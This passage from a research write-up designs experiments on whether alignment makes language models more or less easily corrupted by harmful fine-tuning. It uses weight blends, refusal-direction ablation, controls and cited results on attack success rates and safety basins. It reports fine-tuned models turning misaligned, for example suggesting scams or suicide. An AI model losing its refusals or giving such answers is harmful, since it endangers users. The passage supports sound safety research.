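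Blends could easily give the same pattern. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) compares the probabilities that a base model, its chat version and a copy fine-tuned on insecure code give to each word of a harmful answer. The chat model gives the harmful words lower probabilities than the base model does, but the fine-tuned copy's probabilities are much like the base model's. If fine-tuning mainly erodes alignment, every blend will end up near the base model, and the chat model will change most simply because it starts furthest away.

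*Language Models Resist Alignment* (2024) claims that the more deeply aligned a model is, the faster it returns to its pretrained behaviour under reverse fine-tuning. According to Bach and colleagues' summary of the paper, larger models decline faster at first and more slowly later. If so, the models could rank differently after a short training run than after a long one, and an experimenter who tests only the finished models would miss the change.

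Schreiber and Goldstein's checkpoints offer a rough example. In both runs, DeepSeek-V3.1's chat version was still aligned at step 8 of 40 and misaligned soon afterwards. The base model became misaligned in only one run, and not until after step 36. This is weaker support for the claim about speed than it looks, because Schreiber and Goldstein date misalignment from the point where the difference becomes statistically significant, and the base model's scores seem to be noisier. In the base model's other run, a gap of 1.34 points was not significant, while a gap of 1.02 points in Qwen3-235B was. A fixed threshold, such as a 10-point rise in misaligned answers, would allow a fairer comparison of speed.

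### Why one dial is not enough

Let S be susceptibility, A alignment and C capability, and suppose that S depends only on A and C. Write S_A for the effect of one more unit of alignment at fixed capability, and S_C for the effect of one more unit of capability at fixed alignment. Changing λ changes A at the rate A′ and C at the rate C′, so

dS/dλ = S_A · A′ + S_C · C′

The experimenter can measure dS/dλ, A′ and C′, which leaves one equation with two unknowns, S_A and S_C. The equation gives S_A directly only if C′ = 0.

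An experimenter who wrongly assumes that capability is flat would divide dS/dλ by A′ and get

estimate = S_A + S_C · C′/A′

The last term is the error. It also vanishes if capability has no effect on susceptibility, but that is one of the things the experiment is meant to test.

Here is an example with invented numbers. Alignment is in log-odds of refusal, capability is in points on a long mathematics test, and susceptibility is in points of misaligned answers:

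| Edit | Change in A | Change in C | Change in S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raising λ from 0.8 to 1 | +2 | +4 | +2 |
| Restoring the refusal direction, from s = 0.5 to s = 0 | +4 | +1 | −3 |

An experimenter who had only the first row and assumed that capability was constant would conclude that each unit of alignment adds 1 point of susceptibility (2/2), and so makes the model more fragile. Under the same assumption, the second row alone gives −0.75 points per unit. These opposite signs suggest that the assumption is wrong.

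#### Adding the second equation

Using both rows gives

2 S_A + 4 S_C = 2

4 S_A + 1 S_C = −3

The solution is S_A = −1 and S_C = 1. In this example, alignment protects the model and capability makes it more fragile. The first estimate had the wrong sign because the more aligned blend was also much more capable.

Two equations have a single solution only if

A_λ · C_s − A_s · C_λ ≠ 0

where the subscript marks the dial that causes the change. In the example this is 2 × 1 − 4 × 4 = −14. In words, the two edits have to trade alignment against capability at different rates. Raising λ adds 2 points of capability per unit of alignment here, and restoring the refusal direction adds only 0.25.

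If the rates are nearly the same, a solution exists, but small measurement errors can change it a lot. Suppose the second dial is instead a vector whose full strength adds 2 units of alignment and 3 points of capability, so that the true change in S is +1. If the experimenter mistakenly measures +2, the solution becomes S_A = 1 and S_C = 0, which attributes the whole change to alignment. The same 1-point error with the ablation dial would give S_A = −0.71 and S_C = 0.86, which are close to the true values.

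An alignment vector can serve as the second way to vary alignment only if its reference gives it a different direction from the interpolation. Subtracting the chat-minus-base vector from the chat model repeats the interpolation, so its equation adds no new information. A vector from a contrastive pair, or from the instruction-tuned model, is more promising.

#### What a single dial can still rule out

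Varying λ alone is sometimes enough to interpret the result. Suppose that capability rises with λ and that greater capability never makes a model harder to corrupt. The error term is then zero or positive, so the estimate of S_A can't be too low. If susceptibility stays flat or falls as λ rises, S_A must be zero or negative, which means alignment isn't making the model fragile. If susceptibility rises, the result is much less informative, because either alignment or capability could be the cause. The interpolation series is therefore worth running first, although the assumptions about capability may be wrong.

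### When alignment or capability has several parts

With several kinds of capability, each adds a term:

dS/dλ = S_A · A′ + S_1 · C_1′ + S_2 · C_2′ + …

An average over the capability tests can hide changes in individual capabilities that affect susceptibility, S. Suppose that over some range of λ, knowledge falls by 4 points and mathematics rises by 4, leaving the average unchanged. If knowledge has no effect on S and each point of mathematics adds half a point, S rises by 2 points, and an experimenter who checks only the average would attribute the whole rise to alignment. Gemma-3-12B shows a similar pattern between λ = 0.4 and λ = 1, where its score falls by 4 points on MMLU-Pro and rises by 17 on hard mathematics.

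Ablation mainly changes refusals, whereas λ changes refusals, honesty and benign conduct together, so A isn't quite the same quantity in the two equations. Splitting A into refusals and benign conduct leaves three unknowns, including capability, so the experiment needs a third intervention, such as a contrastive vector for honest or benign behaviour.

In general, there must be as many dials as causes, and no dial's effects can be a linear combination of the others'. Equivalently, the matrix with one row per dial and one column per cause must have full rank. A cause that no dial changes can be left out, so an experimenter could ignore knowledge if it stayed constant throughout.

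Short courses of mathematics training could supply another dial. They would change more than mathematical ability, since Perin and colleagues found that training on school mathematics problems alone made an aligned model answer more harmful requests. The dial would still be useful as long as it changed the causes in different proportions from the other dials.

In practice it is better to build more models than there are unknowns. Three values of λ combined with three values of s give nine models, and a regression of S on A and C uses all nine:

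S = b + S_A · A + S_C · C

Nine points also show how well the equation fits. S may not be a linear function of A and C, because derivatives describe small steps and refusal rates can change abruptly along the path. Alignment may also matter more in a capable model than in a weak one, which would require an extra term for A times C. Moving each of the two dials by only one step would give a perfect fit even if the equation were wrong, so it would not reveal either problem.

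### Controls

The equations assume that an edit affects susceptibility only by changing alignment and capability. It might also do so by disturbing the weights.

A random edit of equal size tests whether disturbing the weights is enough to change how easily a model is corrupted. For each blend, the experimenter moves the chat model the same distance, matrix by matrix, in a random direction. For ablation, the experimenter removes a random direction. A small random edit should leave refusals and test scores almost unchanged, so if the randomly edited model is easier or harder to corrupt, the disturbance is the likely cause. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) compares pruned and unpruned versions of Qwen2.5-14B, both fine-tuned on narrow harmful data, and includes a random edit of matched magnitude in its tests of general ability. In one example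 about making money quickly, the unpruned model suggested a scam and the pruned one suggested reselling goods. A random edit is a fairly lenient control, though, because it spreads the change thinly over billions of directions while a real edit concentrates it in a few.

A fixed prompt format rules out differences that come from the prompt. The format has to be the same in further training and in the tests, so Peng and colleagues kept each chat model's own system prompt while fine-tuning it. Even a fixed format can favour some models. *When Does Interleaving Prevent Emergent Misalignment?* finds that lengthening the standard test prompts substantially shifts the measured misalignment of Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters. If the effect of prompt length depends on model size, it may also differ between blends, so the experiment should include both short and long prompts.

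**A fully retrained comparison model** tests whether the result is specific to blends. The experimenter trains the base model in the ordinary way, but with less alignment data, until it refuses about as often as one of the blends. If the two are equally easy to corrupt, the blend is probably a fair stand-in for a retrained model. The comparison model needs its own misalignment score from before the bad training, because it may not start at zero. Wang and colleagues scored OpenAI's helpful-only GPT-4o, a model of this sort, at 7% misaligned before any bad training, for answers such as suggesting suicide to a vulnerable user.

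Running **several seeds** shows how much of a difference is due to chance. In Schreiber and Goldstein's two runs, DeepSeek-V3.1 lost 3.06 and 4.42 points of alignment. Llama-3.1-70B lost 0.99 and 2.06, so it counted as misaligned in one run and narrowly missed the threshold in the other. Perin and colleagues trained one edited model three times on the same ten examples, and the resulting models answered 12%, 38% and 77% of harmful requests.

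The number of runs needed for an 80% chance of detecting a difference d between two models is roughly

n = 2 × 7.84 × σ² / d²

for each model, where σ is the standard deviation between runs. With σ = 33 points, as in that edited model, detecting a 20-point difference takes about 43 runs each. With σ = 6, as in the same model before the edit, it takes two. A pilot with a few seeds per model is therefore worth doing before anyone fixes the size of the experiment.

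**Equally fast learning** is an easy control to forget, but a model that barely learns the bad data will look robust. *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2026) tested defences against emergent misalignment during fine-tuning and checked whether each still let the model learn the narrow task and unrelated harmless tasks. One defence, which penalised the model for drifting from its original outputs, worked well against misalignment but also stopped the model from learning an artificial arithmetic task, a failure that measuring misalignment alone would have missed.

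The experimenter should record the loss on the bad data throughout training and compare the models once after the same number of steps and once at the same loss. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) tests how closely misalignment tracks the amount a model has learned from its narrow data, across many pairs of models and datasets. If the two are closely correlated, a difference in learning speed could be mistaken for a difference in susceptibility.

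Neither comparison is always the right one. A well-aligned model may assign lower probability to bad answers, which would give it larger gradients and make it learn those answers faster. This fragility would be a real effect of alignment, and matching the models on loss would remove it from the result.

### The nearest evidence

#### Models past the aligned weights

Perin and colleagues started from Llama-2-7B and gave it preference training on 65,600 examples about helpfulness and harmlessness. They subtracted the base weights, kept only the six strongest directions of the difference in each matrix, and added 1.25 times that part to the aligned model. They then fine-tuned the aligned and edited models on the same data and counted how many of 100 harmful requests each answered:

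| Further training | Aligned model | Edited model |
|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 11% | 0% |
| Dolly (general instructions) | 52% | 7% |
| Alpaca (general instructions) | 32% | 9% |
| 10 examples of total obedience, average of 3 runs | 84.3% | 42.3% |
| 100 harmful examples | 63% | 9% |

The edited model was harder to corrupt in every case, which suggests that more alignment protects a model. But the edit also lowered capability. Before any further training, it cut the model's helpfulness score from 2.08 to 1.79 on a five-point scale, and sample refusals shrank to "No" or "None". Because alignment and capability both changed, this comparison again can't separate their effects. If weaker models are harder to corrupt, some of the protection could come from the lost capability. However, the two models learned about equally well, scoring 37.1% and 36.5% in mathematics after the mathematics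 training.

The attack success rate also varied unexpectedly with the strength of the edit. With the ten obedience examples, it was 84.3% without the edit, 97.6% at a strength of 0.5, 93.6% at 0.75, 46.7% at 1 and 42.3% at 1.25. Someone who tested only 0.5 would have concluded that more alignment makes a model easier to corrupt. When Perin and colleagues scaled every direction instead of six, the rate fell to 51.0% at 0.5 and was back to about 85% at 0.75 and 1.

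#### Models with more alignment data

Perin and colleagues also made something like a retrained dose series. They aligned four copies of Llama-2-7B with 22,500, 32,800, 45,000 and 65,600 examples. All four answered at most 1% of harmful requests before training on school mathematics, and 53%, 32%, 36% and 15% respectively afterward.

This looks like the opposite of "the more aligned, the harder they fall", but that reading has three problems. The paper gives three different figures for the first model (33%, 47% and 53%), and if 33% is right, only the last model stands out. The models also differ in capability, with helpfulness scores of 2.08 for the one with the most alignment data and 1.36 for the one with the least. The result also depends on the further training. With the obedience examples, the Llama model with the most alignment data did worse than the one with the least (84.3% versus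 69.3%). Mistral-7B showed the reverse pattern, in which more alignment data helped with the obedience examples (36.6% versus 48.3%) but not with mathematics (22% versus 12%).

All of these figures measure refusals of harmful requests, so they say little about emergent misalignment.

#### Basin width as a predictor

Perin and colleagues explain their result with the safety basin. Their aligned model sat in a narrow valley close to unsafe weights, and the edit moved it to a wider flat area where the same fine-tuning no longer reached the edge. To see whether their VISAGE score predicts such damage, Peng and colleagues fine-tuned two models and tested them on 520 harmful requests:

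| | Llama-2-7B-chat | Vicuna-7B-v1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| VISAGE score | 85.32 | 73.26 |
| Attack success before training | 0.2% | 2.5% |
| After 10 harmful examples | 85.2% | 89.2% |
| After 50 | 90.2% | 94.0% |
| After 100 | 95.4% | 96.7% |

The model with the higher VISAGE score was slightly safer. But after 10 examples the two models differed by 4 points in the final level and only 1.7 points in the change, and both had lost nearly all their refusals. Two models can't establish a trend, and these two differ in more than their basins. Both come from the Llama 2 base model, but different developers gave them different post-training, and nobody matched them on capability. The paper also gives Vicuna's score as 77.37 in another table, which reduces the difference in VISAGE from 12 points to 8.

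The score could still be a useful extra measurement for every blend. With 20 steps, three random directions and 80 requests, it requires 4,800 answers per model and no training. But it depends partly on alignment, because it averages the model's own safety with that of its neighbours. A blend that already answers half of all harmful requests will usually score low, even if its basin is wide.

The basin account and *Language Models Resist Alignment* also predict opposite results for a series of blends. If distance from the basin's edge protects a model, susceptibility to losing refusals should fall as λ rises, because models near the base end are closer to unsafe weights. If deeper alignment makes a model revert faster, susceptibility should rise with λ.

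#### Size, capability and a benchmark of open models

Domingues and colleagues, who found no clear relationship between susceptibility and size, fine-tuned eight released models on 13 datasets with the same settings. These are averages over the datasets. Susceptibility is the change divided by the room left to get worse, and the last two columns are changes in percentage points during the bad training:

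| Model | Susceptibility | Capability | Coherent answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | −6.7 | −23.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | −1.7 | −11.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.236 | +1.0 | −26.5 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.220 | +1.3 | −14.2 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.217 | −5.9 | −16.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.197 | +0.6 | −12.9 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | +0.3 | −0.9 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | +0.2 | −0.1 |

This is weak evidence against size as the cause, because the models come from different families with different post-training, and each has only one seed per dataset.

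The most susceptible model also lost the most capability. Domingues and colleagues flag any model that loses more than 5 points, since a weaker model can give bad answers without having worse intentions. Gemma-3-4B lost nearly as much but was only moderately susceptible, so capability loss can't explain the whole ranking.

The fall in coherent answers is a bigger problem for comparing blends, because the benchmark leaves incoherent answers out of the misalignment rate. In an invented example, if a model gives 77 coherent answers out of 100 and 40 of those are misaligned, the reported rate is 52%. The true rate could be from 40% to 63%, depending on how many of the other 23 answers would have been misaligned. A blend that becomes less coherent under further training could therefore look more or less susceptible than neighbouring blends for reasons unrelated to alignment. Reporting this range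 alongside the rate would show when that is possible.

Qwen3.8-27B hardly changed. Domingues and colleagues confirmed that its fine-tuning converged, but the model has an unusual design, with full attention in only 16 of its 64 layers. Their training method did not change the corresponding part of the other 48 layers, so the model may be robust, or the training may have missed the parts that matter.
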